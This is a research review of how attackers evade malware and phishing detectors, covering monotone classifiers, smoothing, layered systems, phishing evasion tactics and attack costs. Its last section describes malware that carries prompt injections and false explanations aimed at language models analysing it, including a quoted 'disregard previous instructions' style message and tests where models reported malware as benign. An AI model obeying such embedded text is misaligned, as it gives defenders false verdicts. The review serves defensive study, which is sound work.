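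Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) reduced the loss for Android in *More Is Never Less*. Their detector, MalSets, turns every feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest number in each position. If an app has two features, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4), the detector keeps (0.9, 0.4). If the attacker adds a harmless feature, (0.1, 0.7), it keeps (0.9, 0.7), so no number has gone down. A final step multiplies the numbers by weights and adds them up. With weights of 2 and −1.5, the added feature would lower the score from 1.2 to 0.75, and with a threshold of 1 the malware would evade detection. MalSets allows no negative weights, so adding features can't lower the score. With weights of 2 and 1, for example, the score rises from 2.2 to 2.5.

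Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets and several other detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 new labels, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024.

| Type of detector | F1 score, ordinary version | F1 score, monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model (DREBIN) | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network (DeepDREBIN) | 37.5% | 13.1% |
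| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% |

None of the five attacks got an app past the monotone versions, even with up to 100 pieces of added code. One attack used full knowledge of the model and a search method adapted to MalSets' design. The proof had already ruled out any success, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software matches the mathematics.

The drawback of a monotone detector is that it cannot count harmless features as evidence that an app is benign. If some benign app contains every feature of a malicious one, the detector must score the benign app at least as high, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. This seems to apply to 32% of the malware when the detector uses only 10,000 features, but to 3% when it can use any feature, as MalSets can.

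Whether the monotone version of MalSets is worth using depends on how many malware authors attack the model. With no attacks, its F1 was 38.4%, about ten points below the ordinary version's 48.1%. In a simulation where all malware authors attacked and the altered apps also entered the monthly updates, the monotone version stayed at 38.4%, while the ordinary version fell to 36.7%. The ordinary version fell to 30.3% when the attackers also kept their apps from being selected for labelling.

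### What removal and obfuscation still allow

The proof for monotone detectors no longer applies if any feature value decreases. In the example above, removing the feature (0.9, 0.1) leaves (0.2, 0.4) and lowers the score from 2.2 to 0.8, below the threshold. Malware authors can sometimes remove a feature without losing the function behind it. They can encrypt a web address, look up a suspicious system function while the program runs so that it doesn't appear in the import list, or pack the whole program so that static analysis reveals little more than the unpacking code. Herzog and colleagues accept that removal and obfuscation are feasible but leave them out of their threat model.

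Gimenez and colleagues note that removing a function from the import list requires the source code, which people who rent malware from its developers may not have. Attackers without the source code can still pack their malware. A detector could treat signs of packing as suspicious, but it would then wrongly flag legitimate obfuscated software, as Zhu and colleagues found many antivirus engines do.

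### Certified smoothing

Randomised smoothing can be designed to guarantee that small changes to a file, including removals, will not alter the detector's decision. The detector makes many randomly altered copies of the file, classifies each one and takes the majority result. A small change by the attacker affects only a few copies, or all of them only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority.

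A simple version of the argument for added features shows both the strength of the guarantee and its limits. Suppose the detector makes each copy by deleting every feature independently with probability p, and that it calls a share q of the original file's copies malicious. The attacker adds r features. In a share pʳ of the new copies, all the added features disappear, and those copies look just like copies of the original. At least pʳq of the new copies are therefore classified as malicious, and the verdict is safe as long as

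pʳq > 1/2

If q is 0.95 and the detector deletes 90% of the features, the guarantee covers six added features. Deleting 99% extends it to 63, but the detector must then recognise malware from the remaining 1%. Attackers can easily exceed a limit of 63 features or bytes, because a piece of transplanted code can add several features at once, and the padding attacks that Ponte and colleagues tested added between 500 and 1,500 bytes.

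Gimenez and colleagues doubt that methods such as smoothing suit malware, because keeping a change small matters in a photograph, where people would notice a large one, but nobody looks at the bytes of a program. They add that smoothing significantly lowered accuracy in a 2023 study of Windows malware. It also multiplies the computation needed, since 1,000 copies of a program require 1,000 classifications. The guarantee holds within the certified limit even if attackers adapt, but it does not cover larger changes.

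### Several detectors in sequence

Commercial products seldom rely on one model. Ponte and colleagues built OBELISK, an open imitation of such a product, with three stages. The first compares the file with known malicious patterns (signatures) and a list of known harmless programs. The second is a static model that uses EMBER's features. The third runs the program in an emulator, a simulated computer, and a neural network classifies its behaviour.

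Running a program in the emulator takes about eight seconds, so OBELISK can skip this third stage when the second stage, a static model, is confident. The designer sets a small number d. If the model's estimated probability of malware is d or less, the file passes. If it is 1 − d or more, the detector blocks the file. Only files in between go to the emulator.

Ponte and colleagues compared 37 versions of the system, all set to a false-positive rate of about 1%. One of the fastest, with d at 3.7%, still detected about 96% of the malware. The most thorough version sends every file that the earlier stages have not flagged to the emulator. It took at least four seconds per file on average, roughly ten times as long as the others, and more than 100 hours to train. (If malware is rare, most alerts at that false-positive rate will be false.)

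The researchers then altered 700 malicious files with several methods and counted a file as evading detection if any method worked. The slow version resisted best under nearly every assumption about the attacker's knowledge. In the fast version, attackers could keep a file from reaching the emulator by pushing the static model's estimate below 3.7%. The third stage of the fast version also stopped almost nothing that got past the first two. The team had trained it only on files that were difficult for the static model, 3,373 in all, compared with 67,611 for the slow version. With d at 0.3% and training data filtered in the same way, the fast version's recall under attack was on average less than ten points below the slow version's.

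Signatures were surprisingly useful. In the slow version, they stopped about 75% of the altered files, partly because content copied from other programs can match a signature. When the attacker knew the signatures and avoided them, the share fell to about 25%. Failed attacks still did some damage by forcing more files into the emulator, which suggests that an attacker could deliberately overload the system.

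The attackers in these tests adapted to the first two stages at most. None tried to disguise the program's behaviour or used the whole system's verdict to guide the search, because waiting for the emulator after each attempt would have taken too long. Ponte and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on the system's resistance. Adding a language model as a further stage would also expose the system to text written to mislead that model.

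### The case for worst-case testing

Worst-case testing gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and a chance to adapt to it. The results for adversarial training show why weaker tests mislead. After hardening with APG, a random forest let through 7.8% of the malware that APG altered, which looks like a success. REPLICANT got 77.4% past the same model. An attacker who relearns also does much better than one who doesn't. Hardened detectors let through an average of 9.9% when REPLICANT trained against them afresh, but 0.1% in the test with an old, fixed strategy. (The test periods differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

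The assumption that attackers know the defence is also realistic for much antivirus software. Vendors install signatures and static models on customers' computers, so anyone can buy a copy and study it, as the Cylance researchers did. An attacker with several methods needs only one of them to work on a given file. If three methods each get 20% of files through, the combined rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many of the same files they get through. The average over the methods would be 20% regardless.

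Most criminals may never attack the model in this way, so a company that chose its detector by worst-case results alone could give up ten points of F1 on ordinary malware to stop something rare. None of these experiments measures how often such attacks happen or how much money and effort they take. A company therefore also needs to test detectors under ordinary conditions, at the false-positive rate it can tolerate, to see how much performance it would lose by choosing the more robust one.

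A test that gives the attacker full knowledge of a detector can still be incomplete if it limits what the attacker can change. The attacker who went from 8.7% to 91.3% against hardened detectors had gained more code to add, but no more knowledge of them. Most tests of monotone detectors allow only additions, and those of OBELISK allow only static changes. A worst-case test should also vary the changes allowed, including removing features and packing the program, since a defence may not have been trained on them.

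## How phishers get past deployed phishing-page detectors

A phishing page is a fake web page, usually a copy of a company's login form, that collects the passwords or card numbers people type into it. Phishing pages are better evidence of how criminals usually evade detectors than the experiments on altered malware, which show only what a well-informed attacker could do. Criminals have to put phishing pages online in public, where security companies can collect the ones their detectors misjudge.

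### Address, code and appearance

The simplest defence is a blocklist of known phishing addresses. Browsers check pages against such lists with almost no false alarms, but the lists miss addresses that nobody has reported yet. Detectors for new pages use up to three kinds of evidence. The first is the address, which may imitate a brand's name or belong to a recently registered domain. The second is the page's code (HTML), which shows where its links lead and where its forms send what visitors type. The third is the page's appearance, which a phisher cannot change freely because the page has to look like the real one.

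Yuan, Rado and colleagues (2026), in *I can't recognize (yet)*, describe how a visual detector works:

1. It takes a screenshot of the page.
2. It compares the logo, or the whole page, with stored images of well-known brands.
3. If the page resembles a brand, it checks whether the domain belongs to that brand. A page that looks like PayPal on somebody else's domain is phishing.

If a page matches no known brand, the detector treats it as harmless, because otherwise it would flag every unfamiliar shop's website. The phisher therefore needs a page that looks enough like the brand's to fool people, but not enough for the detector to match the two.

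Commercial detectors may add human review. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that classifies pages with high similarity scores as phishing and those with low scores as harmless. Staff review a queue of pages with scores in between, and their verdicts help to improve the models. The detector does not block these pages while they await review, so users can still see them.

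### Nine thousand uncertain pages

Much research on evasion assumes that attackers compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect a model's score. At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry objected that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues checked this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They found no gradient-based attack in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, so they asked a security company for data from its visual phishing detector.

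In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which were left to experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attributed most of the failures to natural changes that developers could not have predicted and that need not involve any attempt at evasion.

They then inspected 100 of the remaining pages, and two researchers tried to infer how each had confused the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts, grouped here by what the phisher changed:

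| Part of the page | Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Company name | Different lettering | 25 |
| | Name missing | 16 |
| Logo | Blurred | 23 |
| | Missing | 13 |
| | Replaced by another | 12 |
| | Stretched | 11 |
| Rest of the page | Cropping | 20 |
| | Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| | Background patterns | 8 |
| | Obscured "log in" text | 6 |
| | Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tactics. None of the tactics requires knowledge of machine learning, and phishers have used them for decades.

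The researchers could not ask the phishers what they had intended, and a blurred logo may just be a bad copy. More seriously, the sample came from the uncertain cases. A phisher who had successfully optimised a page against the detector would have pushed the page's score into the low range, where the detector passes pages without review. The sample was therefore least likely to include the attacks the researchers were looking for. The study also covered only one company's detector. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove their claim, and later repetitions of it add little. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), for example, relies on their paper for its statement that there is no concrete evidence of gradients in real network intrusions.

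### Later tests of visual and code-based detectors

Larger tests also found that simple tactics work. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven visual methods, all published research models rather than commercial products, on 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They performed 20.7% worse than on the curated datasets used to develop them. One older method, PhishZoo, detected 78% of the phishing pages but also flagged 93% of the harmless ones.

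Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some phishers removed or recoloured the logo, and some used logos that the model confused with harmless ones. Others exploited how a detector works, for instance by leaving out the login form it checks for.

Yuan, Rado and colleagues tested an attack on the first step, the screenshot. Two of the detectors they studied take it after about two seconds, but web pages take 7.2 seconds to load on average, according to another study they cite. If the logo hasn't fully appeared by then, the detector may find no brand to compare. When a quarter of the logo was visible in the screenshot, the detection rate fell from 100% to zero for two detectors and to 30% for a third. The initial rate was 100% partly because the researchers had chosen pages that one of the detectors already caught. Researchers who had worked with a security company on an earlier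 study confirmed that the company has similar problems with real pages. The attack requires no gradients, and a test that altered only finished screenshots would have missed it.

Detectors that read a page's code avoid this particular weakness. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, in *PhishLang* (2026), built a browser extension in which a small language model reads the page's forms, links, scripts and similar elements. In their own tests, it detected 91.4% of new phishing pages, more than twice as many as the next-best tool they tried. They also cite an earlier evaluation in which the detector built into Google's browser caught only 14%. They tested PhishLang against 16 kinds of evasion and developed six countermeasures to the ones that worked. In the first laboratory test, the model's precision was 95% on data that was almost half phishing, which suggests that it wrongly flagged around 4% of harmless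 pages. At that rate, most warnings during ordinary browsing would be false, because phishing pages are much rarer there than in the test data.

### Whether people notice the changes

A phishing page must deceive a person as well as evade a detector, whereas malware that evades a detector only has to run. Yuan, Hao and colleagues tested whether phishing pages that evade a detector still deceive people, using 470 participants in the United States. They first trained their own detector, which read page code and had a recall of 98%, and then altered phishing pages in four ways that got past it.

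Each participant judged screenshots of 15 pages showing well-known brands, seven of them genuine. For 235 participants, the remaining eight were ordinary phishing pages. The other 235 participants each saw four of the altered pages and four of the real evasive pages from July 2022 instead.

| Phishing pages | Share recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| New background, extra images at the bottom or visible password | 50–56% |
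| Added typing errors | 85% |
| Real evasive pages from 2022 | 63% |

Three of the four alterations did not measurably change how many people were deceived, and even participants who recognised those pages as phishing seldom mentioned the alteration. The fourth, typing errors, cut the share of people deceived from 49% to 15%. The real evasive pages deceived 37%, about a quarter fewer than the unaltered pages. The evasive tactics may not explain that difference, because the real pages were different pages and covered only eight of the fifteen brands.

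Participants knew that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more careful than usual. They were not shown web addresses, though seeing them might have helped some participants. People did slightly worse on brands whose sites they visited often, perhaps because familiarity made them overconfident.

Draganovic and colleagues showed real evasive pages to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were crude enough that people suspected them, but the best ones deceived nearly all participants, including those who worked with computers. Because a page that no one believes does little harm, a company could use such tests to decide which detector misses to fix first.

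### Queries and working time in the 2021 contest

Researchers often measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries it sends to the model, but a contest run by Microsoft shows that this measure is incomplete. *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced a phishing track that would run from 6 August to 17 September. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detection models would rate them harmless. The pages had to look exactly the same as before, so that the changes could not make people more suspicious. Contestants could see the models' scores for the pages they submitted, but not the models themselves. Ties went to the team that had sent fewer queries.

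The winning team, from the security company Kaspersky, got all ten pages past all seven models with 320 queries, according to the organisers' account in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021). They finished in the last hours of the contest. The third-placed team used 608 queries but was the first to submit a solution. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed the submissions and found that both teams had relied on their knowledge of the field.

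The winning attack used about half as many queries as the third-placed one. A criminal who wanted a working page quickly would have preferred the third-placed attack. But the contest did not record working hours, and a team that submits last may have started late or spent time reducing its query count because the rules rewarded that.

In 2022 the organisers stopped counting queries against contestants. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that the phishing models received 78,214 requests and that the winner did not send the most. Real services do not usually let outsiders query them so freely.

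### Facebook's four layers

The contestants attacked models directly. A spammer on Facebook faces a system in which the model is only one part. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe its spam detector as four layers:

- The top layers block attacks on a large scale, including attempts to learn from many queries. They do not necessarily use machine learning.
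- The system as a whole combines machine learning with other methods.
- Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, is most useful in the last layer, but few events get that far.

The system responds after a delay, and its response depends on several layers, so a spammer whose post disappears may not know which layer caught it, or even that a model was involved. The malware experiments usually gave the attacker a clear verdict after each query, which makes learning much easier. Even a perfect attack on the last layer's neural network would not help if an earlier layer had already blocked the account that sent the spam.

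Facebook's engineers also require their detector of abusive accounts to use evidence that attackers cannot easily change (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, *Deep Entity Classification*, 2021). The same principle applies to detecting phishing pages, since a phisher can redraw a logo in minutes but cannot change the age of a newly registered domain.

### When an evasion pays

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that threat models should include costs, since criminals will not launch an attack that costs more than it brings in. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any costs in money, and none measured human effort.

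The idea can be written as a simple sum. Let p be the chance that a page gets past the detector, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it does not, such as a wasted domain. Preparation, including working time, costs P, and each of q queries costs c. The attack pays if the expected profit is above zero:

expected profit = pG − P − qc − (1 − p)L

A phisher could either blur a logo by hand or build software that optimises pages to evade the detector.

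| | Blur by hand | Optimise |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | $50 | $2,000 |
| Queries | None | 500 at $0.10 |
| Chance of getting through | 30% | 60% |
| Gain if it does | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Loss if it does not | $100 | $100 |
| Expected profit from one page | $480 | −$890 |

Optimising doubles the chance of success but loses money on a single page. If the software also works for later pages, each page earns $1,110 before subtracting the $2,000 cost of building the software, and optimising becomes the better choice from the fourth page on. A large criminal operation might therefore invest in methods that would lose money for a small one.

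The defender can change this calculation without improving the model. If the company takes pages down sooner, so that a successful page earns only $500, blurring makes $30 a page and the software needs twelve pages to become more profitable than blurring. Retraining the detector often enough that the software stops working before the twelfth page would make the software a bad investment.

### Cheap changes and expensive ones

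*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) measured how much effort it takes to evade four models. It used 11,055 websites from a public dataset, each described by 30 features with the value −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate). The attacker could only make features look more legitimate. One step on a feature such as the security certificate counted as 1 unit of effort, because a phisher can make the change within a day. One step on a feature such as the domain's age counted as 4, because it takes weeks. For each detected page, a search found the set of changes that got it past the model with the least total effort.

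The four models' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median cost of evasion was 2 for all of them. Just three features accounted for 82% to 96% of the changes. For one model, these were the certificate, where the links lead and where the forms send their data.

A better model may not make detectors harder to evade. If phishers can get at least half of the detected pages past the detector with one change of the easiest kind, the median effort needed for evasion cannot exceed the effort of that change, whatever the model. To raise the median, the defender has to remove the easily changed features or make them harder to change.

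Removing only some of the easily changed features achieved little. Allagan and colleagues tried a set of eight features that mostly take weeks to change, but it still included the certificate. Under stricter rules, which barred the phisher from making a suspicious domain fully legitimate, 17% to 19% of pages could no longer get past the three models built from decision trees. For the remaining pages, the median cost was still 2. Accuracy fell to about 90%, and the fourth, linear model stopped none of the evasions.

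Unlike the invented example, this study leaves out the phisher's gain, the loss from failed attempts and the time needed to find which changes work, so it shows which changes are cheapest but not whether an attack would be profitable. The dataset dates from 2015 and contains no visual features, and the researchers changed lists of features rather than working pages.

The higher price for changing a domain's features is also open to question. Allagan and colleagues justify it with evidence that most phishing campaigns last less than a day, too short a time to build up a domain's reputation. But phishers can prepare domains in advance. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied messages that had got past every security layer at five companies over ten months. Most of the domains they led to had existed since long before the messages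 arrived. (Employees had reported these messages, so the study missed any that deceived everyone.)

Phishers can also host pages on legitimate cloud platforms such as GitHub Pages and Cloudflare Workers, where a new page may immediately appear to have an old, busy and respectable domain. Kaspersky (2026) counted more than 390,000 phishing attacks that used such platforms in twelve months.

### Whether AI agents change the economics

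The claim that attackers prefer simple methods is older than today's capable AI agents. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a tweet quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the real expense was "building a tool that can create a diverse set of attacks", not computing an adversarial example. Agents are good at this kind of engineering. If an agent cut the preparation cost in the invented example from $2,000 to $200, optimising would make $910 on the first page. Blurring would make $530, even if the agent did it for free.

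There is good evidence that agents can replace expensive human effort in related work. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that in a hacking contest with 403 registered teams, four of seven AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges and worked about as fast as the best human teams. Agents have improved greatly since then. But contest puzzles differ from phishing, and solving them does not show that an agent would make evasion profitable. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) evaluates offensive and defensive agents by both their success and their spending on models and tools. A similar test of agents against phishing detectors would show how far the cost of evasion has fallen, especially if it also counted the time people spend supervising the agent.

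Some parts of an attack would remain about as hard with agents, because an agent still needs feedback from the detector, and a system like Facebook's gives little feedback and blocks accounts that send too many queries. Agents also make simple methods easier. A phisher whose blurred pages succeed 30% of the time could use agents to publish more of them, in greater variety. Most of the 9,000 pages from July 2022 had confused the detector only because they were unfamiliar, and agents can produce many unfamiliar pages.

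Attackers could also search systematically without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the best result and repeats. An agent could run such a search against a copy of a detector and stop as soon as a version got past it. The absence of gradients in past attacks is therefore no reason to expect only crude ones, although none of these studies measures how often phishers already use agents this way.

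## Malware that addresses the language model analysing it

Security companies now use language models to explain suspicious files as well as to classify them. VirusTotal, for example, has a feature that describes in plain language what code does. Some malware authors have responded by putting text in their programs for the model to read. The text does nothing when the program runs and is there only to change what the model reports.

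### One input for the question and the file

An analysis pipeline usually works in three steps:

1. A program extracts material from the suspicious file. For a script, this may be the whole source code. A compiled program is often too large to pass on, so the pipeline takes its readable text, the names of the system functions it imports and similar details.
2. The pipeline combines this material with its standing instructions and the analyst's question, and sends everything to the model as one text.
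3. The model returns a verdict and an explanation, often in a fixed format that other software can act on.

The weakness lies in the second step. Developers can mark where the file's contents begin and train the model to prioritise their own instructions. But the model processes all the text in the same way and is trained to follow instructions, so a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction may change its answer. This is called prompt injection.

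Suppose an analyst asks a language model whether a script steals passwords. Forty lines of the script do this, and a comment above them tells AI tools that another team has already approved the file. The computer that runs the script skips the comment, but the model receives it along with the analyst's question. A reliable model would treat the comment as something the script's author wrote, and probably as a bad sign, but a less reliable one might treat it as information from the analyst.

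This kind of evasion takes much less work than altering malware to pass a conventional classifier. The attacker needs no stand-in model or stock of harmless code, and adding a comment can't break the program.

### Attempts since January 2025

The earliest example known to Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, dates from January 2025. It is a short script called FRUITSHELL, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer and is described by Fetterman (2026) in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. Its author had added a two-line comment telling AI tools that the script only did harmless arithmetic. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four actors.

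Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program called Skynet that someone in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The program contained instructions for any language model analysing it to disregard its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis without following the instructions. The program seemed unfinished, since it printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it anywhere, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the text.

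Similar text then appeared in packages that developers download from public code libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* describes a JavaScript package containing a message apparently meant to make AI scanners treat the package as safe. The security company Koi Security flagged the package anyway.

In June 2026, attackers who had planted malicious Python packages tried to make the language model analysing them refuse to answer. *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (OSV, 2026) reports that one file in the campaign contained text about weapons of mass destruction, a subject most commercial models will not help with. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis of such a file. The text came before the malicious code, so a scanner that stopped at the text would never reach the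 code.

The antivirus company ESET found the same idea in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. The script installed a program that brings in further malware, and a comment in it contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. It inferred the group's aim from the comment and did not report testing whether any scanner refused to analyse the script.

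By July 2026 Talos had collected 84 samples from four malware families, including FRUITSHELL. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that Talos's software finds them by searching records about files, including text extracted from the files, for phrases addressed to AI tools. The count therefore doesn't measure what share of malware contains such text, and the search will miss phrases that its filters don't cover. Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect the text because it has to be readable to work. That seems right for pipelines that pass on the file's text unchanged, but an agent that decodes hidden strings could find text that a search of the original file had missed.

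None of these cases is a demonstrated bypass. An investigator would have to run the same file through the same product with and without the added text, repeat the test because models' answers vary, and find that the text changed the final verdict. The use of such text is evidence that malware authors expect language models to read their files, but only weak evidence that it works, because they can easily copy a comment without ever learning whether it helped.

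### Cloudflare's experiment of April 2026

Cloudflare uses language models to look for abuse among Workers, the small programs that customers run on its network. In March 2026 its researchers found a script with thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI systems, in several languages. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes the experiment that followed. The researchers took 100 scripts that they had confirmed to be malicious or abusive, added between one and more than 1,000 deceptive comments to them, and asked seven models to judge them. They made 18,400 calls in all.

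| Condition | Scripts classified as malicious |
|---|---|
| No added comments (average) | 67.3% |
| Comments under 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments over 25% of the file | 99% |
| File under 500 KB | Nearly 100% |
| File over 3 MB, with or without comments | 12–18% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can make a model more likely to judge code harmless, while a large number exposes the attack. Some results for individual models support this. For the most vulnerable model, 20 comments cut detection from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 comments, another model's detection rate rose to 91%, apparently because it treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. In an earlier and smaller test, which used short excerpts with the comments in one block, the comments mainly backfired for most of the cheaper models.

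The averages for the comment ratio are harder to interpret because the ratio depends on file size. If each comment is 100 characters long, 20 comments make up 20% of a 10 KB file but less than 0.1% of a 3 MB one. Even 1,000 comments exceed a quarter of the file only if it is smaller than 400 KB. The group with few comments must therefore contain most of the large files, which the models usually missed anyway, and the group with many comments must consist largely of small files, which they nearly always caught. File size could explain much of the gap between 53.3% and 99%. In one size group, adding 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 points.

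All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. A model that flagged every script containing a note to AI tools would do very well on this test, but would also flag legitimate programs whose developers leave instructions for coding assistants.

The detection rates by comment ratio also leave out malformed answers. With more than 1,000 comments, some of the strongest models returned garbled text or refused. If 20 of 100 answers were unusable and 79 of the other 80 were "malicious", the published rate would be 99%, but a pipeline that acted only on valid verdicts would block only 79 of the 100 scripts.

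### Malicious code lost in ordinary code

The low detection rate for files over 3 MB has little to do with deception. Many of these files bundle large, legitimate libraries with a few malicious lines, such as code that sends stolen data to a Telegram account.

A model can miss the malicious lines for two reasons. First, its context window limits how much text it can read at once. In this experiment, the windows held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, and Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit. Any file over 3 MB was too large for every model, so its malicious lines may have been cut. Second, Cloudflare reports that models missed malicious code even when it fit in the window, because so much harmless code surrounded it. The published rates don't separate these two causes.

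A model that follows an instruction in a malicious file has received the malicious code and may even have understood it, but the added text changes its verdict. Deleting that text should restore the right answer. Deleting every comment does almost nothing against dilution, because the malicious code is hidden among other real code, and even a model immune to instructions in files would fail to detect it. Dilution resembles the padding that gets Windows malware past conventional detectors. It can also happen by accident, because honest developers bundle libraries too.

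Attackers have also tried to fill the model's context window. ESET mentions a JavaScript package that repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. Such repetition is easy to detect and remove, unlike a genuine library that the program may need.

### Rates that cannot be compared

In October 2026 Fetterman reported that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This is a different measure from Cloudflare's 14-point fall in detection, so the two figures do not show that attacks became more than twice as effective after April.

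Talos's figure covers only the best techniques, while Cloudflare's averages seven models, some of which the comments hardly affected. The figures also measure different things. Cloudflare's 14-point fall is a share of all verdicts, about a third of which were wrong before anyone added comments. As a share of the scripts the models had detected without comments, the fall is 21%. This is still a net figure, because the comments made some models more likely to flag scripts as malicious. The companies also used different malware.

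The choice of model alone can move the rate from zero to over 80%. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, added text to 50 malicious Windows programs and 40 malicious Linux programs. In the Windows test they counted only the 35 programs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified as malicious before the change. Text that directly ordered Gemini to report a harmless file changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign. A false account of what the program was for had much more effect:

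| Model | Windows, benign | Windows, any milder verdict | Linux, benign | Linux, any milder verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 of 35 | 0 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 of 35 | 0 | 3 of 40 |

"Any milder verdict" includes "suspicious" and "unknown" as well as benign. These verdicts still help an attacker if analysts deal with "malicious" files first. The figures for GPT and Claude may overstate the effect. Choi and colleagues selected the Windows programs by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other two models may already have rated some of them only suspicious.

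Gemini followed none of the commands in the file, but a false explanation usually misled it. This suggests that resistance to commands is a poor guide to resistance to false claims. The explanation fit the Windows programs better than the Linux ones, which probably accounts for some of the difference in results between the two.

Security companies ran all of these tests and chose the models, and most of these companies sell products that address the problem. Cloudflare doesn't name its seven models, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment or check whether newer versions do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the oldest of the three models that Choi and colleagues tested, so its score of 30 out of 35 is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

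### Cleaning the input

The simplest defence is to delete comments before the model receives the code. Cloudflare calls this trivial but highly effective for scripts. It also recommends replacing variable names with neutral ones, since an attacker can give a harmful function a reassuring name.

Deleting comments would not have removed Skynet's message, which was text inside the program itself. The model may need such text because it can also contain the addresses of an attacker's servers. The deleted comments are useful evidence, so a pipeline would do better to pass them to a separate check than to discard them. A search for known phrases would have caught all ten scripts with the FRUITSHELL comment, though attackers can easily reword it.

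For large files, a pipeline can compare bundled libraries with the official versions and set aside exact matches, which leaves less code for the model to read. A library in which an attacker had hidden malicious lines would not match, so it would not be set aside. Cloudflare also advises cutting introductory text and standard library code first when a file is too large.

A defender can also split the file and have the model check each piece, but this raises more false alarms. If a harmless 3 MB file goes to the model in 30 pieces and each piece has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the file has a 26% chance of at least one, assuming independent errors. The model could also miss malicious behaviour that is spread over several pieces, much as vulnerability detectors miss flaws that depend on code outside the function they are given.

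### Separating evidence from instructions

Fetterman recommends building pipelines that always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. The easiest way to attempt this is to tell the model to do so. Choi and colleagues added a few sentences to the prompt, warning Gemini that the attacker controlled the file's text and that any claims in it needed checking. In a fresh run on the 35 malicious Windows programs, the number judged benign fell from 29 to 15, which is still 43% of the malware. They tested no harmless programs, so they could not tell whether the warning would also cause false alarms.

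Choi and colleagues propose that ordinary software should check whatever claims it can before they reach the model. If text in a file names a well-known company as the file's maker, a program can check whether the company's digital signature is present and valid. The model then receives the claim marked as verified, unverified or contradicted, so its analysis doesn't have to depend on how plausible the claim sounds. They did not test this proposal. It would probably work best for software from large companies, because many small developers don't sign their programs and their true claims would remain unverified.

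Separation matters more when the model is an agent with tools. Check Point Research warned in 2025 that some analysis set-ups already let a model run commands on a computer, and ESET adds that attackers might hijack the unpacking tools an agent calls. An injected instruction could then cause harmful actions as well as a wrong verdict, so the agent should run on an isolated machine with as few permissions as possible.

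### Other detectors alongside the model

A comment addressed to a language model has no effect on software that doesn't interpret language. According to the analysis that Schneier quotes, signatures, structural checks of the code and behavioural rules all still worked on the Python packages. Running the file in a sandbox (an isolated test computer) is especially useful because comments don't affect what the program does.

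Adding text can still cause conventional detectors to miss malware by accident. When Choi and colleagues scanned their 50 altered Windows programs with Microsoft's Windows Defender, it missed 10 of the 39 it had detected before the changes. Defender doesn't interpret the false explanation as a language model would, so it probably missed them because the added material changed details of the file that its signatures and rules relied on.

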